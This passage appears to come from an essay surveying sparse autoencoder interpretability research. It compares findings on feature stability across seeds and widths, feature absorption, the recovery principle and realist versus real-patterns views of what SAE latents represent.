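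Two of the three latents were easy to tell apart, because one fired mostly on letters and the other on digits. This difference helps predict the next token. The tokenizer groups neighbouring digits together, so a token made of digits is rarely followed by another. The third latent had no obvious rule until the researchers noticed that the strings that activated it contained encoded readable text, a distinction they had not set out to look for. For example, one of the tokens that activated it most decodes to six spaces.

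Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited width would return an idealised set of "true features". Many of these would come in groups with similar directions, and a narrower dictionary would summarise each group with fewer latents. On this account, splitting shows the same features in more detail, and the single base64 latent was coarse but not mistaken. A defender of real patterns can accept all of this except the assumption that there is a finest level of detail, so the base64 case doesn't favour either realism or the real-patterns view.

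Another of their observations fits the photograph comparison less well. When they traced latents for technical writing from narrower to wider dictionaries, they found that latents at one width both split and merged to form those at the next. If coarse latents only summarised groups of finer ones, we would expect splitting without merging. Instead, some latents in the two dictionaries seem to cut across each other, as climate zones cut across countries.

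### Changing only the random seed

Dictionaries of the same width can also differ. An SAE's weights start out as random numbers, and a number called the seed determines which ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) changed only the seed. They trained their SAEs with the same settings on the same activations in the same order.

Latent 12 in one SAE need not correspond to latent 12 in another, so comparing two SAEs starts with matching their latents. Paulo and Belrose compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair every latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They did this once with the encoder's vectors, which are used to compute the latents from an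 activation, and once with the decoder's, which are used to reconstruct the activation from the latents. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings paired the same two latents and both similarities were at least 0.7.

A similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees. Random directions in these spaces are nearly at right angles, so two directions are unlikely to be this close by chance.

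Only about 30% of features were shared between SAEs with 131,072 latents on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for SAEs with 32,768 latents on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, and about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added SAEs with new seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

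Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given this description, a language model could tell active from inactive texts with 86.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Yet the latent's partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and a quite different description. An auditor looking for a latent for legal citations could therefore find a good one or miss it, depending on the seed.

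How much two SAEs agree also depends on their design. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs agreed less when they had more latents or when more of their latents were active, and agreed more after longer training. SAEs that penalise the sum of the latents' values, an older type, agreed more than top-k SAEs. Earlier studies of narrower SAEs of the older type had found that more than 90% of latents were shared.

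Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined these differences on a larger scale by training 96 top-k SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active at a time. They counted a latent as present in another SAE if any of that SAE's decoder directions had a similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of latents were stable (present in at least 95% of the others), and about 10% were unstable (present in at most 5%).

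With the older sparsity penalty and about 62 active latents, 81% of latents were stable and only 0.3% unstable. But these SAEs accounted for 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the top-k SAEs. So dictionaries can agree more partly because they account for less of the variance. Still, a design can improve agreement without losing accuracy. A third type of SAE, which learns a separate threshold for each latent, accounted for 90% of the variance with 60% of latents stable, compared with 50% for an equally accurate top-k SAE.

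The sparsity level can matter even more. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs from three seeds at each of three sparsity levels on a 512-dimensional layer of Pythia 70M. They counted a latent as stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs at the same sparsity level. The share of stable latents was 64% with 64 active latents, 56% with 128 and 3.4% with 256. Most latents in the SAEs with 256 active latents hardly ever fired, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable. These SAEs can use half as many latents at once as the layer has dimensions, so sparsity does little to narrow down the possible descriptions.

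### Why do the unstable latents differ?

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the SAE's training loss, which has many local optima, or solutions that no small change would improve. Realists can therefore reply that a unique best dictionary might exist even if training usually fails to find it. They can also point out that the uniqueness theorem discussed earlier applies only to dictionaries that describe every activation exactly.

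Gerasimov and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. They found that the unstable latents in different SAEs lie in much the same region of activation space, even though the individual directions differ. In the simplest case, that region is a plane. Any two non-parallel arrows in a plane can be combined to reach every point in it (if negative amounts are allowed), so two SAEs could describe the same plane with different arrows.

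A test of the idea used artificial activations with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features had unrelated directions, and the other twenty all lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the eighty almost perfectly. The twenty in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, and the SAEs' latents matched the true directions poorly.

This result helps both sides. It shows that dictionaries can disagree about real features, since the experimenters put all twenty into the data. But it also shows how activations can violate the realist's assumptions. The theorem requires that no small group of directions can cancel out, and any three directions in a plane can if negative amounts are allowed. If real models have many features like this, the theorem doesn't imply that they have a unique efficient dictionary.

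The percentages also overstate how much the disagreement matters for reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted latents from the SAE's description and passed the result back to GPT-2. Deleting stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones, a ratio they chose because unstable latents fire less often. The labels of unstable latents also tended to be about word fragments, capital letters and punctuation, while those of stable latents were more often about phrases and broader topics. The stable latents may be enough for someone who wants a summary of what GPT-2 represents, but they may not be enough for an auditor looking for something rare.

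More training doesn't seem to eliminate unstable latents. In the same GPT-2 setting, their share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

### Agreement about directions and agreement about texts

Some researchers are more optimistic about agreement, partly because they measure it differently. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three numbers for each pair of SAEs: the average similarity between a latent and its closest counterpart, the share of latents whose similarity to that counterpart exceeds 0.7, and the share that meet Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule. The same two dictionaries can score high on the average and much lower on the strict rule.

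Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should prioritize consistency between runs and that high consistency is achievable. Their main figure for top-k SAEs on a language model's activations is an average similarity of 0.80 after matching. This doesn't mean that 80% of features are shared, because the same average could come from a dictionary in which every latent has a fairly good match or from one in which most have nearly perfect matches and the rest have none.

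Two dictionaries with very similar directions can still represent the same text differently. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that this can happen even with identical directions. In the earlier example of patients' consent, two encoders could share all three directions and still select different latents for the same activation. Nelson and colleagues therefore call an SAE identifiable only if independent runs give both nearly the same directions and nearly the same active latents for each activation, apart from the latents' order and sign.

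They tested this on a layer of Pythia 160M, using top-k SAEs with 4,096 latents and 40 active at a time. After matching, the average similarity between directions was 0.81, close to Song and colleagues' figure. But for a given activation, only about 40% of the latents active in at least one SAE were active in both, which means the two SAEs shared roughly 23 of their 40 active latents. A variant that lets latents take negative values raised the average similarity to 0.87 and the overlap to 63%, or roughly 31 latents out of 40.

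This is a serious problem for anyone who uses latents to explain particular outputs, because two researchers with similar lists of features could still give quite different accounts of which ones were active when a model refused a request.

Nelson and colleagues also prove that two SAEs' dictionaries and active latents must nearly coincide if both SAEs reconstruct activations accurately enough, the directions that occur together are distinct enough, and the combinations are varied enough. On artificial data built from 4,096 random directions, their best method reached an average similarity of 0.999 and an overlap of 99.7%. On Pythia, the same method reached 0.80 and 38%, slightly worse than an ordinary top-k SAE, although it reconstructed the activations more accurately.

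They think the remaining obstacle is optimisation. Another possibility is that Pythia's activations, unlike the artificial data, aren't sums of a few fixed directions. The experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right, but it shows that success on artificial data is weak evidence about a real model.

Nelson and colleagues point out that agreement between runs is necessary but not sufficient for finding a model's true variables. At most one of two incompatible lists can be right, but runs that give the same list may share a bias or agree because of how researchers set them up. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders* and the other studies above compare different seeds for this reason, and *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the apparent stability of one proposed design to a shared starting point. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the original Gemma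 Scope collection had started from the same seed, which may explain some of the similarities that others had found between its dictionaries.

### Stitching dictionaries together

A wider dictionary might contain everything in a narrower one plus some extra features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find a *canonical* set of units, which they define as one that is unique, complete (nothing is left out) and atomic (no unit can be divided into smaller ones).

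To test whether a narrower SAE was complete, they added latents to it from a wider one, a procedure they call stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the new latent supplies information the narrower SAE lacked, and they call it a *novel latent*. If the reconstruction gets worse, the new latent mostly duplicates information already there, which is then counted twice. They call this a *reconstruction latent*, and it can still be useful if one removes the latents it duplicates.

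Trying every combination would take far too long, so Leask and colleagues classified a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the narrower SAE was below a threshold. They used 0.7 for SAEs on GPT-2 and 0.4 for two SAEs on Gemma 2. This is a rule of thumb, but latents below the threshold tended to improve the reconstruction.

One study compared eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with widths from 768 to 98,304. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-narrowest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the narrowest. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the narrower SAE had similarities of about 0.3. On texts where this latent was active, the narrower SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other texts, while the wider SAE's error was 0.29 higher.

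Leask and colleagues turned one SAE into a larger one step by step. They added the novel latents one at a time, then replaced groups of old latents with the corresponding reconstruction latents. On average, each step reduced the error as the SAE grew from 768 to 12,288 latents.

So narrow dictionaries are incomplete. A realist can accept this, since nobody should expect 768 latents to cover everything GPT-2 represents. The other half of the study is harder for a realist to accommodate, because it suggests that wider dictionaries have a different fault.

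### Taking "Einstein" apart

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the narrower SAE, much as "red circle" resembles both "red" and "circle". To find out how common such compounds were, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE* on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their GPT-2 dictionaries, using the directions in place of activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and represented each direction as a sum of about four of them.

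The direction for Albert Einstein, for example, decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that start with a capital E. To check that the decompositions made sense in general, the researchers gave GPT-4o mini the labels of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they described. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. When the researchers replaced them with their closest counterparts from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the decompositions became only slightly less accurate.

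Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in wide dictionaries are often not atomic, and that no single width gives a unique and complete list of atomic features. They advise researchers to try several widths and use whichever suits the task.

The evidence for compounds is good, but it doesn't show that "Einstein" is nothing but a compound. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. Some of the rest may distinguish Einstein from other famous German physicists whose names start with E. The study also covered just two fairly small models and no very wide dictionaries.

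### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues give the most developed realist reply. They argue that if a model is built from atomic features, we should expect its dictionaries to differ in some ways but share the most common atoms.

Number the atoms from most to least common, and let pᵢ be the probability that atom i is active on a text from the training data. For a dictionary with m latents, define the tail as

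T(m) = pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M

This adds up the probabilities of all the atoms that would be left out if the dictionary contained exactly the m most common ones. The *recovery principle* is a theorem that the dictionary recovers atom i whenever

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. To recover an atom, a dictionary must have a latent that points in almost the same direction and another (in practice the same one) that is active on almost the same texts. C is larger if we demand a closer match.

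The theorem assumes that the dictionary's error is within a fixed factor of the lowest possible for its width, that the analyst has chosen the right number of active latents, and that for any two atoms, each sometimes occurs without the other. A separate version covers hierarchies such as "animal" and "dog". The idea is that someone limited to a small vocabulary would mostly keep the words they need most often rather than invent new compounds.

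As the dictionary gets wider, the tail shrinks and rarer atoms pass the test. But the guarantee is weak. If the probabilities fall in proportion to 1/i², for example, the number of atoms that the theorem guarantees grows with the square root of the width, so quadrupling the width doubles that number but halves the guaranteed share of the dictionary. Peng and colleagues found much better recovery in simulations and don't think their bound is the best possible.

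This makes the principle hard to refute. It predicts that many features will be shared, but not how many, because C is unknown. A result of 70% supports it, but a result of 20% wouldn't clearly have counted against it.

### Testing the principle on embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested three consequences of the theory on the two embedding models mentioned earlier, using about 90 million texts and nine widths from 512 to 131,072.

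The theory implies that many features in a narrow dictionary should reappear in every wider one. To test this, decoder directions were matched one-to-one with a threshold of 0.7. In dictionaries with 4,096 directions, 72.6% of the directions for the Gemini model and 69.4% for the Llama-based model had a match in all five wider dictionaries. When latents were compared by the texts on which they were active instead of by their directions, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%.

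It also implies that dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features common in both. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched. Their baseline was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. At most 15% of its directions matched, with a median of 1%.

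The low PCA score shows that similar data don't automatically produce similar directions. But PCA is a rather easy baseline to beat, because its directions must be at right angles to each other and it isn't optimized for sparse descriptions. SAEs might agree more than PCA because they find atoms, or because they are all trained to produce the same kind of sparse summary.

A wide enough dictionary should contain both "animal" and "dog", so a broad latent that splits into narrower ones as a dictionary gets wider should eventually come back. The researchers looked for latents that matched categories in known hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. On average, both broad and narrow categories were easiest to find in the two widest dictionaries.

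The clearest case was a latent for words starting with "a". In the Gemini dictionary of 512 latents, it fired on 96% of words starting with "ab" and 88% of those starting with "ap". At 2,048 latents, the figures were 24% and 34%, because separate latents fired on most of these words instead. At 131,072, the figures rose to 95% and 93%, even though that dictionary also had separate latents for "ab" and "ap".

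This was a risky prediction, since many researchers had assumed that latents only become more specific as dictionaries get wider, so it deserves some credit for coming true. However, the wider dictionaries also had more active latents. When Peng and colleagues gave the narrower ones the same 128 active latents as the widest, the parent no longer disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from too tight a limit on active latents. This helps realists who want to explain splitting as a mistake, but they still need a way to find the right limit.

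### Which dictionary contains the atoms?

Peng and colleagues explain what happens at intermediate widths by describing some latents as *molecules*, meaning mixtures of several atoms. One latent in the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. In the widest dictionary, each of the three had its own latent.

Nobody knows the true atoms, so the researchers used the widest dictionary's latents as stand-ins and described the narrower dictionaries' directions as mixtures of them. The widest dictionary's own latents are perfectly pure on this measure only because each is compared with itself.

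Leask and colleagues did the opposite, describing a wide dictionary's latents as mixtures of a few broader ones and concluding that the wide dictionary's latents were the compounds. If we can write "Einstein" in terms of "scientist" and "German", and a broad latent in terms of several specific ones, we can't tell from the decompositions alone which latents are the atoms. Similarly, we could define "sibling" as "brother or sister", or "brother" as "male sibling".

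Peng and colleagues have some independent evidence for preferring the widest dictionary. Their theory predicts that related latents that overlap because they all contain the same broad atom will stop overlapping once that atom has its own latent. Among the latents for words starting with "a", the median similarity between directions was 0.144 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents and 0.008 in the widest one. This fits the prediction, but it covers only one family of latents in one model, and they present this part of their work as illustrative.

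### Comparing 30% with 70%

Paulo and Belrose's 30% and Peng and colleagues' 70% don't contradict each other, and the newer result doesn't replace the older one, because they measure different things. The 30% is the share of a very wide dictionary that reappears when the seed changes, while the 70% is the share of a fairly narrow dictionary that reappears in wider ones. A narrow dictionary mostly contains common features, and a wider one gives each of them more possible matches.

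Peng and colleagues also changed the seed for three of their Gemini dictionaries, which allows a fairer comparison:

| Study | Model | Width | Condition for a match | Share matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding | 512 | Decoder directions | 92% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding | 4,096 | Decoder directions | 87% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding | 32,768 | Decoder directions | 54% |
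| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | Encoder and decoder | 30% |

At 32,768 latents, the two studies differ by only about twelve percentage points, and Paulo and Belrose used the stricter rule. The kind of model may account for some of the remaining gap. An embedding model's final output summarizes a whole text, whereas Paulo and Belrose studied a middle layer of a language model. Peng and colleagues leave tests on the residual stream for future work.

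Both studies also find that agreement falls as dictionaries get wider. Paulo and Belrose take this to mean that SAEs diverge with scale. But the number of shared features can rise while the proportion falls. In the Gemini dictionaries, the number rose from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856. The recovery principle predicts that the number will grow, so the falling proportion doesn't refute the principle.

Disagreement between dictionaries is a problem for the stand-in atoms. Peng and colleagues trained their widest dictionary, with 131,072 latents, from only one seed. If agreement keeps falling beyond 32,768 latents, fewer than half of the latents in that dictionary would reappear in one of the same size trained from another seed. Those that reappeared might still be atoms, but the others could hardly all be atoms.

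The 70% figure depends partly on how many latents can be active at a time. When this limit was 128 instead of 32 for the dictionary of 4,096 latents, the share of its latents that persisted in all the wider dictionaries fell from 72.6% to 58.7% for Gemini and from 69.4% to 63.6% for the Llama-based model.

Findings also differ on whether the shared features are the common ones, as the recovery principle implies they should be. For the three widest source dictionaries, Peng and colleagues found that a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time. In Lim and colleagues' study of Pythia 70M, the corresponding figure for stable latents was only 61%, where 50% would mean no connection. The closeness of a latent's direction to its nearest neighbours in the same dictionary predicted stability much better, at 82%. Crowded latents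 were more stable than isolated ones, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequent latents had counterparts in every other SAE, but that many unmatched latents fired more often than the average shared one.

Some of this may come from different definitions. Lim and colleagues excluded very rare latents and counted every time a latent fired, while Peng and colleagues counted only fairly strong activity. But frequency alone doesn't explain which features dictionaries share in every model.

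### How the three views fare

Wider SAEs trained on the same model agree on a smaller share of their latents, and some disagreement remains after long training and across many seeds. This contradicts the simplest realist prediction, which was that any well-trained SAE would find the model's features and a wider one would find them more completely.

The recovery principle is a better version of realism, because it explains how one set of atoms could produce both a shared core and a lot of variation. But we should also expect a shared core on the real-patterns view, because a pattern that greatly shortens the description of the activations will be worth including at almost any width and from any seed. The return of lost parents is somewhat better evidence for realism, since Peng and colleagues derived it in advance. It still doesn't favour realism strongly, because on either view a dictionary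 that has enough latents, and can use enough of them, can include both "animal" and "dog".

The views differ more about the features that dictionaries don't share. A realist should attribute these to too few latents, the wrong sparsity level or poor optimisation, and should expect better methods to remove them. A defender of real patterns thinks some would remain even among the best possible dictionaries, just as the two interpretations of Ella fail in different places.

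One result gives the realist some support. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many SAEs, built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often, and trained it briefly. It was about as accurate as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable latents, so at least some disagreement can be avoided without losing accuracy. But the further training also made some of the latents less stable, which suggests that unstable directions can help to describe the activations. And the method that worked almost perfectly on artificial atoms did no better than an ordinary SAE on Pythia. At present, the real-patterns view fits the results with fewer extra assumptions, though they don't refute a realist who expects large improvements in training.

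The most awkward result for deflationists comes from a control experiment in which Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. A language model could still write high-scoring labels for many of the latents, so an analyst who looked at a single dictionary might have thought it had found real features. But the share of stable latents was much lower than in the trained model. Someone who defines a feature as whatever one SAE produces has to say that both models have features in the same sense, and can't explain why half of the latents reappear almost every time in the trained model. The obvious explanation is that training gave GPT-2 some structure that the SAEs detect. A deflationist like Egan can accept this, because her argument is about the labels, not whether the structure exists.

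## What the method adds to what it finds

Dictionaries of the same model might disagree because the model has no single set of features, or because SAEs distort the features it has. Feature absorption is probably the best-understood distortion. It can happen even when an experimenter has built a known set of features into the data, so finding it in a language model doesn't show that the model lacks such a set.

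### Why merging is cheaper

Suppose a model represents dogs and labradors with two perpendicular directions of length one. All labradors are dogs, so the activation is (1, 1) for labradors and (1, 0) for other dogs. An SAE with two latents could use one for each direction. The L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' values, would then be 1 + 1 = 2 for a labrador.

The second latent could instead point along (1, 1). That latent alone, with strength √2 ≈ 1.41, reproduces the labrador activation exactly. The penalty on total strength falls from 2 to 1.41, with the same reconstruction and the same number of latents in the dictionary. No exact reconstruction can have a lower penalty, because vectors of length one can't add up to a point 1.41 from the origin unless their strengths total at least 1.41. A penalty on the number of active latents would also be lower after the merger, since one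 latent replaces two.

The "dog" latent now has to stay off for labradors, or the reconstruction would include the dog direction twice. An analyst reading the texts that activate it would find poodles and terriers, and would probably label it "dog" without noticing the exception.

### Absorption in language models

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, produced this effect with four made-up features in perpendicular directions. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them perfectly. The researchers then made a rare feature, present in 5% of inputs, occur only with a common one, present in 25%. The common feature's latent stopped firing whenever the rare feature was present, and the rare feature's latent pointed along the sum of the two directions. The other two latents did not change. Chanin and colleagues also prove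 that absorption lowers the loss in this situation.

"A is for Absorption" tests for absorption in a real model, Gemma 2 2B, by asking it for the first letter of a word, which is easy to check. The earlier example of a "starts with S" latent that leaves "short" to another latent comes from one of Google's SAEs for this model. The main latent has an F1 score of 0.81, where F1 combines false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1. The "short" latent's direction is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's is, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about the same amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

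Removing the "short" latent weakened the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other latent. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent, removing the rest of it had no significant effect. So the "short" latent had taken over the first-letter information.

Chanin and colleagues define the absorption rate as the number of absorbed cases divided by the number of words that a linear probe classifies correctly. A case counts as absorbed only if it meets the probe comparison described earlier and the absorbing latent affects the model's answer much more than any other latent does. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones, and showed no obvious pattern across layers. SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B also showed absorption.

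These rates depend on thresholds the researchers chose by inspecting examples. The rates are probably too low, because the measure misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent fires weakly. The measure also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to a different token. The trend with width matters more than the exact rates, since an auditor who worries that a dictionary is missing something would naturally train a wider one.

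### When two latents can coexist

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a general condition that explains these results. It applies to a dictionary that minimises squared error plus an L1 penalty, with no restriction on how an encoder computes the latents' strengths. For "dog" and "labrador" latents that are sometimes off together, it says that

(1 − cos θ) × (average strength of "labrador" over all texts) ≤ (greatest strength of "labrador" on any text where "dog" is off)

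where θ is the angle between their directions.

The inequality comes from tilting the "labrador" direction slightly towards "dog". The "dog" latent can then be less active whenever "labrador" fires, without changing the reconstruction. The left side is this reduction in activity per unit of tilt. But if "labrador" sometimes fires while "dog" is off, "dog" would have to go below zero on those texts, which the SAE doesn't allow. Raising "dog" a little on every text avoids this, and the SAE's fixed offset can cancel the increase in the reconstruction. The right side is the activity this adds. If the reduction is larger than the increase, the tilt lowers the loss, so the original pair wasn't optimal.

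In a strict hierarchy, "labrador" never fires while "dog" is off, so the right side is zero. The left side is positive unless the two directions are identical. So no choice of angle can make a parent and its child stable.

Absorption solves the problem by preventing the two latents from firing together. If 1% of texts are about labradors, the merged latent has an average strength of about 0.014. It is at 45 degrees to "dog", so the left side is about 0.29 × 0.014 = 0.004, far below the 1.41 on the right. Replacing "dog" with a latent for each breed works for the same reason. Dorrell describes absorption as a kind of feature splitting in which one of the narrower categories is "none of the others".

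### One latent for every ray

If more latents are always available, the sparsity penalty can be reduced outside hierarchies too. Whenever two latents with different directions fire together, a new latent pointing in the direction of the activation can replace them with a lower penalty. Varying strengths no longer keep the parts separate. The vivid red circle discussed earlier, with strengths 2 and 1, has a penalty of 3 when "red" and "circle" describe it and √5 ≈ 2.24 when it has its own latent.

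With enough width, one optimal dictionary therefore has a latent for every activation. It needs fewer latents if some activations lie on the same ray from the SAE's fixed offset, because these differ only in strength and can share a latent. Activations very close to the offset need no latent. When Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 available latents on points arranged in a cross, it used only four, one for each arm. A language model's activations presumably line up much less neatly, so splitting could continue until there were almost as many latents as activations.

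This counts against Bricken and colleagues' conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return the true features. They trained with the same loss, although their SAE's simple encoder might not have been able to reach this optimum. The optimum is less of a problem for the real-patterns view, because Dennett's test, unlike the L1 penalty, takes into account the storage needed for all those directions.

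### Familiar and unfamiliar text

Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained with an L1 penalty on one layer of GPT-2. About 3,700 latents fired often enough to test on 65,024 tokens from the web-page dataset used to train the SAE. None of the 14 million ordered pairs of these latents violated the condition, nor did any larger set that Dorrell tried. Dorrell also found no violations on English Wikipedia.

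French and German Wikipedia and computer code did produce some violations. For example, one latent fires on foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". On French Wikipedia it fires so widely that it is on whenever a latent for words like "as" is on, so the two look like a parent and a child. Violations also became more common when Dorrell applied the SAE to earlier layers of GPT-2, rising from none at layer 7 to 22 at layer 6 and 146 at layer 4.

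The violations show that latents don't satisfy the condition automatically. But it is quite easy to satisfy, because the right side is a maximum, and a single token on which the child fires without the parent can be enough. The GPT-2 result therefore rules out strict hierarchies among the latents tested, but not pairs that nearly always obey one. A dictionary that satisfies the condition may still not be optimal, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient. In practice, the condition may be most useful as a quick warning to an auditor that a dictionary doesn't suit the texts being audited.

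### Does the network lack hierarchy?

A model may have a general representation of dogs even if an SAE has a latent for each breed and none for dogs in general. According to Dorrell's argument, an optimal dictionary would omit the general latent even if the model had a "dog" direction and added a "labrador" direction to it. For first letters, a probe also gives independent evidence of what the SAE leaves out, since it can find "starts with S" in the activation for "short".

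The argument doesn't show that models have hierarchies, though. As with the coloured shapes, a model that looked up stored vectors could have the same activations as one that added directions together, so missing parents are weak evidence for or against a hierarchy.

A defender of real patterns could say that both descriptions of the activations are real. They need not favor "dogs other than labradors" just because the SAE learns it. An L1 penalty is twice as large for a strength of 2 as for a strength of 1, but a strength of 2 doesn't take twice as many bits to write down. "Dog" is also a shorter description of what a latent is about than "dog, except for labradors".

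### Can wide dictionaries recover both parent and child?

Peng and colleagues' version of the recovery principle for hierarchies implies that a wide enough dictionary has latents for both "dog" and "labrador". This seems to contradict Dorrell, but the two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about the data and about how the analyst measures a dictionary's quality.

Peng and colleagues use only the reconstruction error as the loss. The analyst fixes the number of latents that can be active, and using a second latent adds no penalty as long as this limit allows it. Their theorem also covers only dictionaries whose directions are well separated, which excludes those with many latents in the same plane, such as one latent for every ray. It also assumes that the strengths of parent and child vary freely.

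An invented example shows why these assumptions matter. Suppose three texts about labradors express the concepts "dog" and "labrador" at different strengths. One dictionary has a latent for each concept. Another replaces the "labrador" latent with one for a mixture of the two concepts, in the direction (1, 2).

| Strengths of "dog" and "labrador" | Total activity with separate latents | Total activity with "dog" and the mixture | Squared error with the mixture |
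| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.62 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 2.24 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 2 | 2.5 | 2.01 | 0.2 |

If two latents can be active and only error matters, the separate latents are better because they describe all three texts exactly. The mixture fails on the third text because it contributes too much "dog", and the "dog" latent can't be negative to cancel the excess.

The mixture reduces total activity by 1.63 units but has an error of 0.2, so it lowers the loss if the L1 penalty is more than about 0.12 per unit. With a smaller penalty, a smaller tilt still lowers the loss. A mixture along (1, 4) describes all three texts exactly with 6.4 units of activity, while the separate latents need 7.5, so the separate latents aren't optimal at any positive penalty.

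A fixed limit on active latents doesn't prevent absorption if the limit is too low. Suppose 40 features are active in a text but the SAE can use only 32 latents. Merging "dog" into "labrador" then makes room for another feature, so the limit has much the same effect as a penalty. This may be why Chanin and colleagues found absorption in top-k SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B. This explanation also fits Peng and colleagues' finding that the latent for words starting with "a" stopped disappearing once they let narrower dictionaries use more latents.

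Peng and colleagues apply the same idea to an SAE that Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic's researchers found latents for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, near the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. On Peng and colleagues' account, these latents point in similar directions because each contains the same atom for the region, and a lower sparsity penalty would let that atom have its own latent. By Dorrell's argument, a lower penalty would not be enough if every text about Alcatraz were also about San Francisco, because any L1 penalty above zero favours merging.

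It is unclear which assumptions are closer to the truth for language models. Free variation requires texts that are strongly about labradors but hardly about dogs, which sounds odd, although a model's strengths may not match our idea of what a text is about. Peng and colleagues also assume that the same number of features is active in every text. This is surely false of real text, so any fixed limit is probably too low for some texts and too high for others. Their simulations suggest that the limit doesn't have to be exactly right, but they don't show how far off it can be for a real model.

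The experiments don't settle the matter either, because Peng and colleagues used top-k SAEs on embedding models and Dorrell used an L1 SAE on GPT-2. It would help to train both kinds of SAE on the same activations at many widths and see whether lost parents return in each. If they returned only in the top-k SAEs, a realist would need a reason to think those SAEs are more faithful to the model, other than that they give the hierarchies we expected.

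### Dictionaries for untrained models

Researchers often cite people's ability to understand latents as evidence that latents are real. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this kind of evidence on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the original models and on copies with random weights. Some copies had Pythia's weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones, either with or without new word embeddings.

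They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B label each one. They then showed it texts with certain tokens marked and asked it to judge from the label whether the latent fires on those tokens. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector every time a word occurred, so that even two occurrences of "cat" got unrelated vectors.

In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Trained weights had a clearer advantage in smaller models, which is consistent with Bricken and colleagues' finding that label scores separated trained from random one-layer models.

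The latents in the trained and random models were different. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spread across tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models it was usually lower and didn't increase in this way, and many latents fired on only one or a few tokens. A latent that fires only on "cat" is easy to label, and a network doesn't need training to pass on some information about which word it received.

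A high label score is evidence that a latent tracks something intelligible in the text, but not good evidence that the model learned to represent it or uses it. Even in the untrained network, the "cat" latent could be a real pattern in Dennett's sense, because it could help compress the activations. Calling a latent "real" in this sense may therefore claim less than researchers intended. A realist who wants to identify the model's own variables needs other evidence, such as stability across seeds, which did distinguish Gerasimov and colleagues' trained copies of GPT-2 from their random ones.

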